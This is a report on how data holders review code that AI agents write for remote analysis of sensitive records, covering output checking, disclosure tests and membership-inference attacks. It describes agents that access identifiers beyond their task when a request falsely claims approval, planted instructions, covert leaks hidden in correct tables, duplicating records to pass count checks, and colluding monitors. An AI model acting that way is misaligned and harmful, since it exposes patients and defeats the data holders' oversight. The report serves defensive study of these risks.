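# Reviewing agent-written code before it runs on sensitive data

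## How code is run on data its author cannot see

In remote analysis of sensitive data, an analyst writes a program, the organisation that keeps the records (the data holder) runs it, and the analyst receives only the results. Hospitals, statistical offices and technology companies use this method to let researchers study their records without handing out copies. The analyst can now be an agent, an AI system that plans, writes and submits analyses itself. The data holder decides which programs to run and which results to release. When the analyst is an agent, the data holder has to judge programs that no person wrote, and results that may look like ordinary tables but reveal someone's record.

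Data holders make that judgement at two points. In code review, they inspect a submitted program before it runs on the real data. In output checking, they inspect the results before those results leave the protected environment, the isolated computer system where approved code runs on the real records (in Britain, usually called a "trusted research environment"). The question is whether reviewers or automated monitors at these points can catch an agent that leaks records through results the rules permit.

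### One submission from start to finish

Suppose a hospital holds the records of 10,000 patients, one row each, with age, sex, home district, length of stay and diagnosis. One diagnosis is so rare that only a handful of the patients have it, and most of them would not want an employer or a neighbour to find out. The hospital asks an agent to produce summary tables showing the number of patients and the average stay for each diagnosis, by age group and sex.

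The agent writes and tests its program on mock data and never opens the patient file. The mock data are invented records with the same structure as the real ones, including the column names and the code for a missing entry. The program groups the rows, counts them and prints the tables. The agent runs it and fixes whatever breaks. The numbers in these trial tables are meaningless, but producing the tables shows that the code works.

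The agent then submits the program. A code reviewer at the hospital compares it with the request and either approves it or sends it back. The hospital runs the approved program on the 10,000 real records inside the protected environment. An output checker examines the resulting tables for anything that would identify a patient, such as a cell with a single person in it, and either releases or withholds them. The agent receives only allowed outputs, which are the kinds of results the rules permit to leave the environment, such as a table of counts or a regression coefficient.

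The code reviewer decides before any results exist, and the output checker may have to decide from the tables without seeing the records behind them.

### OpenSAFELY and PySyft

OpenSAFELY is a platform for research on English health records. The Bennett Institute at the University of Oxford leads its development, and NHS England is responsible for the data. Nab, Schaffer and colleagues (2024) reported in *OpenSAFELY* that the platform covered more than 99% of the population of England. By January 2026, however, researchers had lost access to records from one of its two suppliers because of a funding question.

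A researcher starts by writing a query that selects patients and variables. The platform then generates mock data, which it calls "dummy data", to fit the query, independently of the real records. Nab and colleagues distinguish this from synthetic data, which usually imitate a real dataset. Code developed on dummy data cannot contain anything about a patient. However, dummy data do not reproduce the relationships between real variables, and researchers cannot use them to judge in advance whether a study is feasible. In the hospital example, the agent could not learn from dummy data how many patients have the rare diagnosis.

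Once the code works, the researcher uploads it to the code-hosting site GitHub and presses a button to submit it (Bennett Institute, 2025). The platform runs the job automatically inside the data centre and records it in a public log. The researcher can then view the unchecked tables remotely through Airlock, a viewer inside the secure environment that restricts very large files and certain file types. This step suits a person better than an agent, because an agent that runs on an outside company's servers can read the tables only if they are sent to those servers, and sending them there is already a release.

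To get results released, the researcher fills in a form explaining each file, and two trained checkers examine the files, usually in under half an hour. The checkers have no direct access to the raw data, according to the Bennett Institute's *Output checking helps to keep private data safe* (2025). OpenSAFELY's *Review process for release requests* defines the three grades they can give each file. "Approve" means the file can be released. "Approve subject to change" means the type of result is acceptable, but the researcher must fix a disclosure problem. "Reject" means results of this type cannot be released at all. A file is released only when both checkers have approved it.

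OpenSAFELY has no equivalent rule for the code. Nab and colleagues list code review among the practices that the platform encourages but does not enforce. Researchers must publish their code when they share their results, or within 12 months of running it on real data at the latest. This rule may well deter a researcher with a reputation to protect, but it does not block any code before it runs. The Bennett Institute has also hosted work on CodeBot, an AI prototype that looks for mismatches between a paper's description of an analysis and the code behind it. Its developers have evaluated it on finished OpenSAFELY studies, so it has not yet been used to decide whether code may run.

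With OpenMined's *PySyft*, open-source software from a non-profit foundation, people do most of the judging before the code runs. The outside analyst receives mock data, writes any program they like instead of choosing from a fixed menu of queries, and submits it to the data holder, whose staff approve it or ask for changes. In the strictest setting, no research code runs without employees "observing every line", and an employee carries code and results across an air gap, a physical break between the computers that hold the data and the outside network. A data holder can also set the software to approve some kinds of request automatically, in which case the analyst gets instant results and nobody reads the code.

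OpenMined's *Third-party evaluation to identify risks in LLMs’ training data* describes a demonstration with EleutherAI, a non-profit AI research group, that included reviews of both the code and its results. An outside evaluator searched a private collection of training documents for knowledge about dangerous organisms, using a soil bacterium and two common viruses as harmless stand-ins. The evaluator wrote a keyword search that ranked documents by how often they used a term and how rare the term was elsewhere, tested it on mock data and submitted it for approval. The search flagged about 60 of more than 200,000 documents. EleutherAI inspected the results and released only a summary.

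The search worked better for the bacterium than for influenza. For the bacterium, 79% of the documents it returned were relevant, and it found 79% of the relevant ones. For influenza, the figures were 21% and 57%. To find out why the search had missed so many, the evaluator would have needed to see some of the documents, and OpenMined suggests that a data holder might release small samples for that purpose. So even an honest analyst has good reasons to ask for more than a summary. The demonstration showed that the procedure works between parties who cooperate, but nobody in it tried to smuggle a document out.

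### The Five Safes

Many data holders plan such systems with the Five Safes, a framework that began as a description of a data laboratory at Britain's Office for National Statistics, according to the Bennett Institute's *The ‘Five Safes’ Framework and applying it to OpenSAFELY* (2023). *The Five Safes* sets out the framework's five questions. Is this use of the data appropriate and lawful (safe projects)? Can the users be trusted with it (safe people)? Does the data itself carry a risk of disclosure (safe data)? Does the facility limit unauthorised use and mistakes (safe settings)? Do the results give anyone away (safe outputs)? None of these questions is about the program itself. In practice, data holders rely in large part on trust in the person who wrote it, so OpenSAFELY checks, as far as it can, that new users are trustworthy.

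### How far agents already do this work

To use an agent on protected records, the data holder can either install a model inside the protected environment or keep the model outside and let in only the code it writes. Many protected environments have no internet connection, so a model installed inside must be one that the institution can run on its own machines, which rules out the large commercial models.

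In *Agentic coding without the cloud*, Nixon, Wright and colleagues (2026) at University College London tested eight such local models on 20 data-preparation tasks from Next Steps, a British survey that has followed the same people from age 14 to 32. The tasks called for 102 variables, and experienced researchers had already produced a correct version of each. An agent received the survey files, a description of their contents and detailed instructions, then wrote and ran code on a closed local system. The team accepted an agent's version of a categorical variable if at least 95% of the entries matched the researchers' version.

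The best model, Gemma 4 31B, got an average of 87.9% of each task's variables right and completed 75% of the tasks in full. (In a guest post for DARE UK, a British programme on research with sensitive data, the same researchers describe the 87.9% more loosely, as the rate at which the strongest models completed tasks.) No model ever completed the task on housing tenure, where the categories are specific to the survey.

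The weaker models made what Nixon and colleagues call silent errors. Ministral 3 14B, the lowest scorer among the models that produced usable output, coded a set of missing incomes as 1 instead of −1. The script ran without a warning and the data looked plausible. But in a regression of income at 32 on being in paid work at 19, the error reversed the sign of the coefficient, from −£38.64 to +£10.60. The team found the error only because it could compare the dataset, cell by cell, with a correct one, which a data holder reviewing a new analysis does not have.

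A trial at the Mayo Clinic in the United States supports the same conclusion. *VirtualTrialHarness* (Li, Feng and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent that turns a study plan into groups of patients drawn from hospital records, and physicians and analysts at the clinic review its work. In tests on an invented database of 1,024 tables, the agent delivered fully correct results in 44 of 48 attempts after one clarification of the request. An adapted version of another system, HealthFlow, ran without failing in 41 of 48 attempts but was fully correct in only one. In 23 of those 41 runs, it returned an empty group where there should have been patients. Running without failing is therefore weak evidence that a program does what was requested.

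Some data holders do not allow models inside their secure environments. UK LLC, which runs a British environment for linked survey and administrative data, bars researchers from bringing in pre-trained models or taking any model out, under a policy last revised in May 2026. Where such rules apply, or where a data holder wants a stronger model than its own machines can run, the model has to stay outside and work from mock data.

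### What changes when the author is an agent

An accredited researcher who leaks records can lose access and a career, and may face prosecution, but an agent can't be penalized in these ways. The people who deploy it can, though linking a submission to them may be hard. *Agentic AI Security Considerations*, a guide for research institutions, notes that agents in most research pipelines run under a shared account and that no mature standard yet exists for identifying them. Penalties also do not always deter people. In April 2026, de-identified records of UK Biobank participants appeared on overseas commercial websites. Inoue and Viberg Johansson (2026), in *Ethics of Health Data Infrastructures*, argue that the case shows vetting researchers before access is not enough and that oversight has to continue afterwards.

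Agents also increase the volume of work to check. Nab and colleagues counted 59 completed papers from OpenSAFELY by January 2024, almost four years after it started. An agent can write dozens of variants of an analysis in a day. If two checkers each spend half an hour on a request, a hundred requests a day would take a hundred hours of checking. A data holder with that workload will be tempted to skim or to hand the checking to another AI system.

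Several instances of one model can also work for different projects, each requesting a table that is harmless on its own, and pool what they receive. The same model might even both write the code and review it. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that AI monitoring can fail if the monitor colludes with the model it is supposed to watch.

### Three kinds of untrusted agent

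Treating an agent as untrusted means not assuming that it is honest. There are three reasons to do this, and each places different requirements on the gates.

The agent may simply make a mistake. Asked for a table by age group, it might group the hospital's records by patient number and print 10,000 rows with one person in each. An output checker would stop that, but other mistakes leave no trace in the output. Lee, Banerjee and Lee (2026), in *Accessed, never disclosed*, gave five models clinical tasks on invented patient records, along with a tool that fetched names and other identifiers the tasks did not require. With the loosest instructions, three of the models used the tool in 14% to 97% of trials. The strictest instructions cut this to 1% to 7%, but in roughly half or more of the remaining cases the final answer contained no identifier. Someone reading only the answers would have missed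 these cases, but a log of the agent's actions would show all of them.

Someone may also manipulate the agent through text it has read. A language model receives its instructions and its working material as the same kind of input, so a sentence planted in a document can redirect it. In the hospital example, someone might add a line to the notes accompanying the mock data saying that the quality team requires patient numbers in every table. Lee and colleagues tested a milder version, in which the user's own request falsely claimed that access had been approved. Under all but the loosest instructions, the same three models then fetched identifiers in 43% to 76% of trials, compared with about 1% or less for a plain request. Claude Opus 4.8 did not do so in any condition, and GPT-5.5 did not under the two stricter sets of instructions, so susceptibility depends heavily on the model. The experiment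 did not test text planted in documents.

Lee and colleagues also tested a separate check that approved or blocked each proposed use of the tool before it ran. This nearly eliminated unnecessary access in the one model they tried it on. However, the check used the same definition of a necessary request that the researchers had used to label the tasks, and a hospital's reviewers would seldom have so clear a rule.

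Finally, the agent may leak data on purpose. Somebody with access to its training may have given it a hidden loyalty, or it may have developed its own aims. *AI Integrity* (2026) points to AI control as a way for an organisation to keep using a model that might be compromised like this. AI control is the design of safeguards meant to hold even if the model works against them. A compromised agent can take the gates into account when it writes its code. Instead of printing patient numbers, it can produce exactly the tables the hospital asked for, with every count and average correct, and use some other detail of the tables to tell an accomplice who knows where to look whether a particular patient has the rare diagnosis.

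## What output checkers look for and whom they assume they are checking

To send a message through a correct table, an agent has to get the table past an output checker. The checker relies on statistical disclosure control, the methods statistical offices use to keep published results from revealing information about individuals. The offices first developed these methods to anonymise datasets and protect their own tables. In the 2000s they began extending the methods to the much wider range of results that outside researchers produce.

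### What counts as a disclosure

*Understanding output checking* (Green, Ritchie and Smith, 2020), a report for the European Union's statistical office, distinguishes two kinds of disclosure. In an identity disclosure, a reader recognises a person or group in the results. In an attribution disclosure, the reader connects protected information to that person or group.

Suppose a hospital table shows a single patient under 40 from a small district. A neighbour who knows that a young woman on his street was in hospital can recognise her in that cell, which is an identity disclosure. If the table also shows her diagnosis, he learns something new about her, which is an attribution disclosure. Checkers concentrate on preventing identity disclosure, because he could rarely learn the diagnosis without first recognising her.

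A disclosure must identify someone exactly, but the information it reveals about them can be approximate. Green and colleagues give the example of results showing that the richest person in a named village earned between €740,000 and €780,000. Whether that counts as a disclosure depends on how much uncertainty the statistical office considers sufficient protection.

A reader can also learn about someone without identifying her record. If every patient from one village had the rare diagnosis, anyone who knows a patient from that village can infer that she had it. Green and colleagues call this class disclosure.

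### The main tests on a small table

Part of the hospital's table of patient numbers might look like this before anyone checks it (the figures are invented):

| Diagnosis | Under 65 | 65 and over | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asthma | 214 | 96 | 310 |
| Pneumonia | 88 | 187 | 275 |
| Rare diagnosis | 4 | 3 | 7 |
| Total | 306 | 286 | 592 |

The simplest test is a minimum count. UK LLC's *Statistical Disclosure Control (SDC)* sets it at 10 people and treats zero as a low count too. The same limit applies to percentages and averages, so the agent could not avoid it by reporting the 4 patients as a share of the total. All three figures in the rare diagnosis row fail.

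The agent could replace those three figures with asterisks, but a reader could get them back by subtraction, since 306 − 214 − 88 = 4. UK LLC says one of its most common reasons for rejecting a file is that a reader can still work out the masked figures. It tells researchers to mask along both rows and columns and usually to hide at least two categories. The agent could instead merge the last two diagnoses into "other lung disease", with 92 younger and 190 older patients, so that the reader would know only the sums.

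In larger sets of tables, such gaps are harder to see. *Confidentiality and linked data* (Ritchie and Smith, 2018) describes a 2011 exercise at the University of the West of England. A team took a well-known set of published statistics in which specialist software had chosen the cells to hide. The team joined the tables into one and ran a program that repeatedly narrowed the range of possible values for each hidden cell. The program recovered every hidden value as precisely as the published ones.

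Averages and totals need a test for dominance, which occurs when one contributor accounts for most of a figure. Suppose a cell passes the minimum count because it covers 12 patients, with an average stay of 30.7 days. One patient stayed 340 days, another stayed 8, and the other ten stayed 2 days each. The patient who stayed 8 days can multiply 30.7 by 12 to get a total of about 368 days, then subtract her own stay to learn that the longest stay was at most about 360 days, which is within 6% of the actual figure.

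Checkers can apply the "p% rule" to prevent this. They leave out the two largest contributions, add up the rest and compare the sum with the largest. Here the rest come to 20 days, about 6% of the longest stay (340 days), so the cell fails if the data holder requires 10%. Another rule limits the combined share of the largest few contributors. The two longest stays make up 95% of the total, so the cell would also fail a limit of 90%.

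A checker who sees only the figure 30.7 can't apply either rule, because both require the individual stays. OpenSAFELY's checkers, who have no direct access to the raw data, would need someone else to do the calculation. In practice, data holders often leave dominance to the researcher. SACRO, a British project to automate part of output checking, consulted staff at protected environments for its *Consensus Statement on the use of Automation when Checking the Disclosure Risk* (2023). The staff rarely saw dominance as an issue, because they associated it mainly with business data and thought researchers dealt with it before finishing an analysis. Most researchers may do so, but relying on this leaves the test to the person whose results are under review.

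Class disclosure is harder still to catch with a rule. Treating zeros as low counts helps, because if every patient in a group has the same diagnosis, every other diagnosis has a count of zero. But an analyst can leave out the empty rows. Green and colleagues point out that a checker might block a statement that 0% of a group went to college, yet miss the same fact in a statement that 37% left school without qualifications and 63% got only school qualifications.

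Checkers worry less about results such as regression coefficients, which they class as "safe" because of their mathematical form. For these, they mainly confirm that the model has enough residual degrees of freedom (the number of records minus the number of coefficients), with 10 a common minimum. A model with 20 patients and 20 coefficients has none, so its equation can reproduce every patient's value exactly.

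### Fixed rules and case-by-case judgement

UK LLC applies a fixed rule that rejects any request that includes a count below 10. Preen, Albashir and colleagues (2022), in *A Multi-Language Toolkit for the Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs*, argue that such rules are almost always too strict or too loose. In their examples, a zero in a table reveals something about everyone who lives in a region if it shows that nobody there earned more than a certain sum, but it reveals nothing if it shows that nobody born without an organ developed cancer of that organ.

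Preen and colleagues favour a "principles-based" approach, in which the threshold is only a starting point. A researcher can request an exception by showing that the result discloses nothing sensitive, that it is important and that the request is unusual, and the checker then decides. The SACRO consultation found that British protected environments generally work this way, and that exceptions come up every week or every few weeks.

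Case-by-case judgement allows more useful research to be released, but it gives weight to the researcher's explanation. A language model can write a plausible explanation for almost any table, as often as the checker asks. That is an argument for firmer rules when the analyst is an agent, even if they block some harmless results.

### What the checks involve in practice

According to the Bennett Institute, OpenSAFELY's two checkers have a background in data science, take formal training and must pass an exam. They usually finish checking within half an hour. Researchers do their own disclosure check before submitting anything, and most requests come back in under seven days. Elsewhere, the volume of requests can extend the wait to ten days, according to the SACRO statement.

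In half an hour, a checker can look for low counts, try the subtractions and read the explanation. Without the records, a checker can't recompute the table to find out whether 214 is the true number of younger asthma patients.

Some data holders also narrow the results they have to check. OpenSAFELY's *Permitted Methods Policy* rules out neural networks, random forests and language models, among other methods, partly because their outputs are complex to check. Researchers need special permission to use them even if they don't plan to release the results. UK LLC's ban on taking models out of its environment has a similar effect, although researchers may use some AI methods inside it.

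### What ACRO automates

The SACRO project built its toolkit around a program called ACRO, which runs the standard tests while the researcher works. The researcher types the usual command for a table or a regression with "acro" in front of it. ACRO produces the result and, for tables, marks each cell that fails a test. By default, it checks for fewer than 10 contributors, for dominance at the 10% and 90% levels used above, and for regressions with fewer than 10 residual degrees of freedom.

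The researcher can have ACRO blank out the cells that fail its tests, or keep them and request an exception. In Preen and colleagues' demonstration, the reason given for an exception is "Trust me, I'm a professor!" A human checker then sees the results, the test reports and the researcher's comments together in a viewer.

ACRO gives each result a status of "pass", "fail" or "review". Preen and colleagues state that a pass means the result has met a minimum set of checks that staff would otherwise have made by hand, and does not certify it as safe to publish. ACRO checks each result as the program produces it and does not compare it with others, so it would pass two tables that differ by a single patient. Preen and colleagues explain that data holders often lack clear rules for such comparisons, and that making them afterwards would mean finding all the other relevant outputs.

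ACRO counts the rows in whatever dataset the program gives it, which matters more with an agent than with a researcher. If a hospital keeps one row per admission, one patient with ten admissions would appear as a count of ten and pass. A researcher could easily make that mistake. An agent could also inflate the count deliberately by copying every record ten times before making the table.

The analyst's own program also starts ACRO and can specify which settings file it loads, so a checker would have to confirm that ACRO used the hospital's thresholds. This arrangement suits the toolkit's aim of making disclosure control "something done with researchers rather than to them", but it is weaker against an analyst who wants to defeat the checks.

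The published evaluation of the toolkit is limited. *Semi-Automated Checking of Research Outputs (SACRO)*, by Smith, Albashir and colleagues, includes an account from the Grampian Data Safe Haven, a protected environment in Scotland. Staff there ran the tools on code and results from past projects and compared the warnings with those of human checkers. They concluded that the tools were as accurate as a person but gave no figures. Because human checking was the benchmark, the comparison could not show how many disclosures both had missed. The SACRO statement calls for robust testing across the UK before anyone adopts such a system, and for data holders to monitor the errors of both people and machines.

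### Language models as assistants to checkers

The closest thing to a trial of language models as output checkers is the work of CASD, a French organisation that gives researchers secure access to confidential data. In 2023, it introduced a machine-learning system that warns its experts about risky files, trained on their past decisions to accept or refuse a release. *Enhancing Statistical Disclosure Control using Large Language Models* (Rigaud, 2025) describes how CASD has added language models to make the warnings more reliable. The models find the columns that contain headcounts, so the system can check them against the minimum. They also judge whether a file contains code, structured data or ordinary text, and whether a person could read it.

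The language models inform a risk score, and the experts still review the files the system flags. This could save them time and catch low counts under unfamiliar column names. But a system trained on past decisions learns to recognise the problems checkers have already noticed. If a researcher once hid data in a file and the checkers accepted it, that file would be labelled safe in the training data.

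The software described in sdcMicro's *AI-assisted anonymization* uses language models for a related task, suggesting ways to anonymise a dataset. The models receive only descriptions of the variables, such as names and categories, and never the records. This protects the data from the model, but it does not test whether a model can spot a leak in someone else's results.

### The assumption that the analyst is honest

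Green and colleagues describe output checking as a safeguard against an analyst who, despite training and a secure environment, "may accidentally produce a disclosive output". The Bennett Institute also describes the danger as accidental. The SACRO statement calls outputs the lowest risk of the Five Safes. That ranking makes sense if the data holder has already vetted and trained the researchers and approved their projects.

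Ritchie and Smith consider a deliberate attack in which someone produces a table in one data centre, then produces the same table with one more person included in another, so that the difference reveals that person's record. They write that this is "theoretically possible but makes no sense". They argue that the attacker can already see the data and would run a considerable risk for no gain by hiding it in a result.

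This is a good argument about a researcher who works inside a data centre and can read a neighbour's diagnosis on the screen, but it does not apply to an agent that has worked only on mock data. The agent has never seen a patient's record, so it can learn or pass on the record's contents only through the released results.

Checkers also rely on researchers to use statistics in the usual way. Ritchie and Smith note that the Herfindahl index, a measure of how far a few companies dominate a market, can disclose confidential information in one special case, which is easy to check for. They add that, given how researchers use the index, there seems to be no risk even if nobody checks. A data holder can't assume that an untrusted agent will use statistics the same way.

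### The record of remote job servers

Remote job servers, which run researchers' programs and return only the output, are the closest precedent for an agent that submits code without seeing the data. Ritchie and Smith report that some specialists consider the users of these servers fundamentally untrustworthy and want strong protection for the data, while others think a well-designed system can manage whatever problems users cause.

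Ritchie and Smith call the evidence ambiguous. LISSY, a server for the Luxembourg Income Study, had no confidentiality breaches in over 10,000 requests. Users of Australia's Remote Access Data Library (RADL) made several deliberate, coordinated attacks on it. They wanted more control over the data than the system gave them, and were not trying to identify anyone.

LISSY's record is reassuring about ordinary researchers, but it can include only the breaches that someone noticed, and a leak hidden in a correct-looking result might never have been noticed. RADL shows that people with no interest in exposing anyone may still work together to get around controls that obstruct their research. An agent told to finish an analysis could have the same reason to get around them.

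One argument that users are manageable is that a job server keeps every program it receives. Ritchie and Smith expect the server's manager to notice quickly if someone requests a series of tables to single out one person, because genuine research does not follow that pattern. The stored programs would be just as useful for investigating an agent, but the pattern would be weaker evidence of misuse, because an agent may produce dozens of similar tables during legitimate work.

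### When the approved user is someone else

Vetting also fails when someone other than the vetted person uses the account. An oversight committee at UK Biobank (2026) investigated records that appeared for sale that April and found three listings on a Chinese consumer website. In two cases, the lead researcher said that someone not registered on the project had used a registered researcher's account to export the data. UK Biobank believes nobody bought any of it.

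Researchers were allowed to download their results from the platform but not participants' records, and nobody checked that the downloaded files contained only results. In an early response, UK Biobank's *A message to our participants* announced a strict limit on the size of exported files. In its June report, the committee said that the platform would stay closed until UK Biobank had an output check. The check would probably be manual at first, with an automated system due in early 2027.

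The committee expects the check to make a repeat of the incident impossible. The check should certainly stop an undisguised table with one row per participant. Both the check and the limit on file size would be much less effective against a small leak, since a single digit is enough to reveal whether one patient has a particular diagnosis.

### The "honest-but-curious" analyst in 2026

The assumption of honesty persists in recent systems for remote analysis. In *A Privacy-Preserving Framework Using Remote Data Science for Inter-Institutional Student Retention Prediction*, Fields, Islam and colleagues (2026) used PySyft to let researchers from three American universities build models on the records of 720 students at one of them, to predict which students would leave.

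Fields and colleagues describe their assumed adversary as an "honest-but-curious analyst", a computer security term for someone who follows the agreed procedure but tries to learn as much as possible from what they receive. Their safeguards went somewhat further, since the data owner also checked every submission for malicious code. When one researcher needed a weight for each student, the owner added random noise to the weights before releasing them.

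The assumption was reasonable for a few researchers who knew one another. An agent that writes its program to smuggle out a record is not following the procedure, so it falls outside the definition. The data owner's search for malicious code might still catch the program, depending on how well the agent hid its purpose.

### What European law allows to leave

The EU's European Health Data Space Regulation sets rules for reusing health records in research and policymaking. Under Article 73, users may download only non-personal data, including anonymised statistics, from a secure environment. The public bodies that grant access must review download requests to enforce this limit. They must also restrict access to the people named in a permit and keep access logs for at least a year.

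The permit has to name natural persons, so an agent could not hold access itself. A named researcher would presumably have to submit the agent's code and take responsibility for it. Article 69 offers another route, closer to the agent's position, in which an applicant can request an answer in anonymised statistical form without getting access to the records.

If an agent hid a patient's diagnosis in a table of averages, releasing the table would arguably break the rule, because someone could recover personal data from it. But the reviewer would see only what looked like anonymised statistics, and Article 73 does not specify how to detect anything hidden in them. The European Commission has until 26 March 2027 to set detailed technical and security requirements for these environments.

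### Which untrusted agent the checks suit

Output checking is suited to catching an agent's mistakes. Checkers can stop a table with 10,000 one-person rows, a low count, or a masked figure that a reader could recover by subtraction. They can also stop a manipulated agent if the manipulation is visible in the results, such as patient numbers in every table.

An agent that leaks on purpose can keep every count above 10, mask its tables properly and describe each file accurately on the form. The standard tests can miss the leak because they measure only what an ordinary reader could learn about a patient from the results. An accomplice who agreed with the agent in advance on how to read those results could learn more.

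## Telling from published averages whether a person is in the data

An agent that computes every number honestly and hides nothing in its results can still expose a patient. If it releases enough accurate averages about a group, anyone who already knows a good deal about a person can work out whether she belongs to the group, which is called membership inference.

*A Simple Presentation of Robust Membership Inference Attacks* (Gaucher, Linder and colleagues, 2026) describes membership inference as a test between two possibilities. The attacker has the published results and one person's record, and must decide whether that person, the target, is in the dataset or is someone from the same population who is not in it. The true positive rate is the share of members that the attacker correctly identifies. The false positive rate is the share of non-members that the attacker wrongly calls members.

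### When membership is sensitive

Suppose the hospital keeps a registry of 1,000 patients with one disease. Anyone who learns that a neighbour is in the registry also learns her diagnosis. Dwork, Smith and colleagues give drug trial participants and abortion clinic patients as other examples in *Exposed! A Survey of Attacks on Private Data*. Membership of a national census reveals almost nothing, because nearly everyone is in it. Even there, a successful attack is a warning that the results may also be open to more serious attacks, since Gaucher and colleagues call membership inference the simplest meaningful attack on privacy.

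In attribute inference, the attacker already knows that the target is in the data and wants to learn something else about her, such as whether a hospital patient of a certain age and district has a rare diagnosis. In a registry for one disease, learning that someone is in the data also reveals her diagnosis.

Learning a general fact is different from both. If a study shows that smoking causes cancer, readers can infer something about the health of any smoker they know. The *Exposed!* survey does not count this as a breach of privacy, because readers could infer the same thing even if that smoker had never taken part. Membership inference works only because the target's record went into the results.

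### The basic test

Suppose the registry holds n patients and the hospital publishes, for each of m yes/no attributes, the share of patients who have it. The attributes might be genetic variants, past diagnoses or answers to a questionnaire. For each one, let a be the published share, p the share in the wider population, and z the target's own value (1 for yes, 0 for no). The attacker calculates

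(a − p) × (z − p)

and adds up the m results to get a score. If 50% of the population and 52% of the registry have some attribute, a target who has it gets 0.02 × 0.5 = 0.01, and a target who lacks it gets −0.01. A high score means that the target's values lean towards the registry's averages and away from the population's.

A non-member's values are unrelated to the random differences between the registry and the population, so her positive and negative terms tend to cancel, leaving her score around zero. A member's values contributed to those differences by slightly raising the published share for each attribute she has and lowering it for each one she lacks, so her score tends to be positive.

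The size of this effect is easiest to work out when every attribute is independent of the others and half the population has it:

- For a non-member, the published share differs from p by chance, with a standard deviation (the usual measure of spread) of 1/(2√n). Since z − p is always plus or minus ½, each term has a standard deviation of 1/(4√n). Adding m independent terms multiplies this by √m, which gives √m/(4√n).
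- For a member, the difference a − p includes her own contribution, (z − p)/n. Each term therefore includes (z − p)²/n, which is always 1/(4n). Over m attributes, her score is higher by m/(4n) on average.

Members score about √(m/n) standard deviations higher than non-members, because a member's average score is m/(4n) and the spread is √m/(4√n). The same holds for rarer or more common attributes if the attacker first divides each term by p(1 − p).

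For the registry of 1,000 patients, 100 attributes give a separation of √0.1, or about 0.3, and the scores of members and non-members overlap almost completely. With 25,000 attributes, the separation is √25 = 5, and the scores hardly overlap.

Suppose an attacker tests 100,000 people, including all 1,000 patients in the registry, and sets the threshold so that one non-member in 1,000 exceeds it by chance.

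| Attributes published | Separation in standard deviations | Members flagged (of 1,000) | Non-members flagged (of 99,000) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.3 | about 3 | about 99 |
| 25,000 | 5 | about 972 | about 99 |

In the first case, nearly everyone the attacker flags is a non-member. In the second, about nine in ten of them have the disease.

An attacker needs fewer attributes when the group is smaller. For 40 patients, 1,000 attributes are enough to reach a separation of 5. Attributes that tend to occur together, such as diabetes and a prescription for insulin, add less than independent ones, so a hospital's 1,000 columns may help the attacker only as much as a far smaller number of independent attributes would.

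### Pooled DNA and the closing of open databases

The first such attack came from research on forensic DNA. Investigators often find DNA from many people mixed together and want to know whether a suspect contributed to it. Homer, Szelinger and colleagues (2008), in *Resolving Individuals Contributing Trace Amounts of DNA to Highly Complex Mixtures*, used variants at single positions where people commonly differ. For each variant, they measured how far the suspect's value was from the frequency in a reference population and subtracted how far it was from the frequency in the mixture. A positive result meant the suspect was closer to the mixture. They tested whether the average across variants was reliably above zero.

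They simulated mixtures from the genetic data of 1,423 people. The simulations suggested that 50,000 variants were enough to detect a person who contributed a thousandth of the DNA. This fits the formula, which gives a separation of about 7 for 50,000 independent attributes and 1,000 people.

They also made eight kinds of mixture in the laboratory, from two people to more than 200. In the mixtures of more than 40 people, they identified every contributor with no false positives, including those who supplied only about 0.2% of the DNA. In the two-person mixtures, close relatives of the contributors also tested positive. That weakens the test as evidence against a suspect, but it also means an attacker could use a parent's DNA to detect a participant.

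The result mattered beyond forensics because genetic studies routinely published the same kind of averages. A typical study compared people with a disease to people without it and reported how common each of several hundred thousand genetic variants was in each group. Researchers had assumed that these frequencies could not be used to identify individuals.

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) removed such files from its public databases on 25 August 2008, four days before the paper came out. The Los Angeles Times' *DNA profiles blocked from public access* reported that the two databases covered more than 60,000 patients. According to an NIH fact sheet (2008), the Wellcome Trust Case Control Consortium in England and the Broad Institute in Boston also withdrew their data. Researchers could still apply for access to the NIH files if they agreed to protect them like individual records.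 NIH's *Modifications to Genome-Wide Association Studies (GWAS) Data Access* (2008) warned that an attacker could use odds ratios, which compare how common a variant is in the two groups, in a similar way.

Ten years later, NIH restored unrestricted access to summary results from most of the studies it supports, and judged the risk to participants low and the potential benefits large (*Protecting Participants, Empowering Researchers*, NIH 2018). It kept extra protection for studies that raise particular privacy concerns, such as those of isolated populations or of rare or stigmatising traits. A registry for one disease could easily fall into that group. In December 2025, NIH (2025) asked for comments on another revision of its genomic data policy.

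### Noise does not necessarily stop the attack

Homer and colleagues' test compares the target with accurate frequencies, but an attack can also succeed when the data holder has rounded the averages or added random errors to them. In 2015, Dwork, Smith and colleagues proved in *Robust Traceability from Trace Amounts* that this is possible even when the averages are considerably distorted and the attacker doesn't know how the data holder distorted them.

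Their attacker does not need to know the population's frequencies either, because the values of one other person, drawn at random from the same population, are enough. The attacker measures how well the target's values line up with the published averages, does the same for the other person, and subtracts the second result from the first. If the difference exceeds a threshold, the attacker concludes that the target is in the data.

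With such weak assumptions, the attacker needs far more attributes, on the order of n² instead of n. For the registry of 1,000 patients, that means a million or more, and the proof guarantees only that the attacker can identify at least one member. More accurate averages and a larger reference group greatly reduce the number of attributes needed. If the averages are accurate to within 5 percentage points, the number falls roughly a hundredfold, and the attacker can identify many members.

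Adding noise helps less than one might expect, because using more attributes can offset it. Suppose the hospital adds random noise with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points to each share. Chance already moves each share by about 1.6 points in a registry of 1,000, so the noise more than triples the total spread, and the separation from 25,000 attributes falls from 5 to about 1.5. But the members' scores are still shifted in the same direction, and with 275,000 attributes the separation returns to 5.

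The hospital generally can't avoid this by choosing errors that cancel the lean. Gaucher and colleagues explain that such errors would have to move the averages towards the true population frequencies, which the hospital does not know exactly. If it did know them, it could publish them instead and leave out the patients' records. Noise protects reliably only if the data holder matches the noise to everything it releases, as differential privacy requires.

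### An attack on about a hundred statistics

Most hospital tables have far fewer than 25,000 independent attributes. Mao, Stevanoski and de Montjoye (2025), in *DeSIA*, tested how much a small, fixed set of statistics reveals. They took ten areas from a file of person-level records published by the US Census Bureau. In each area, they treated a tenth of the records, roughly 450 people, as the protected dataset and gave the attacker the rest as reference data. The released statistics were counts picked at random from standard census tables, such as sex by age for one racial group, with one count for every four people.

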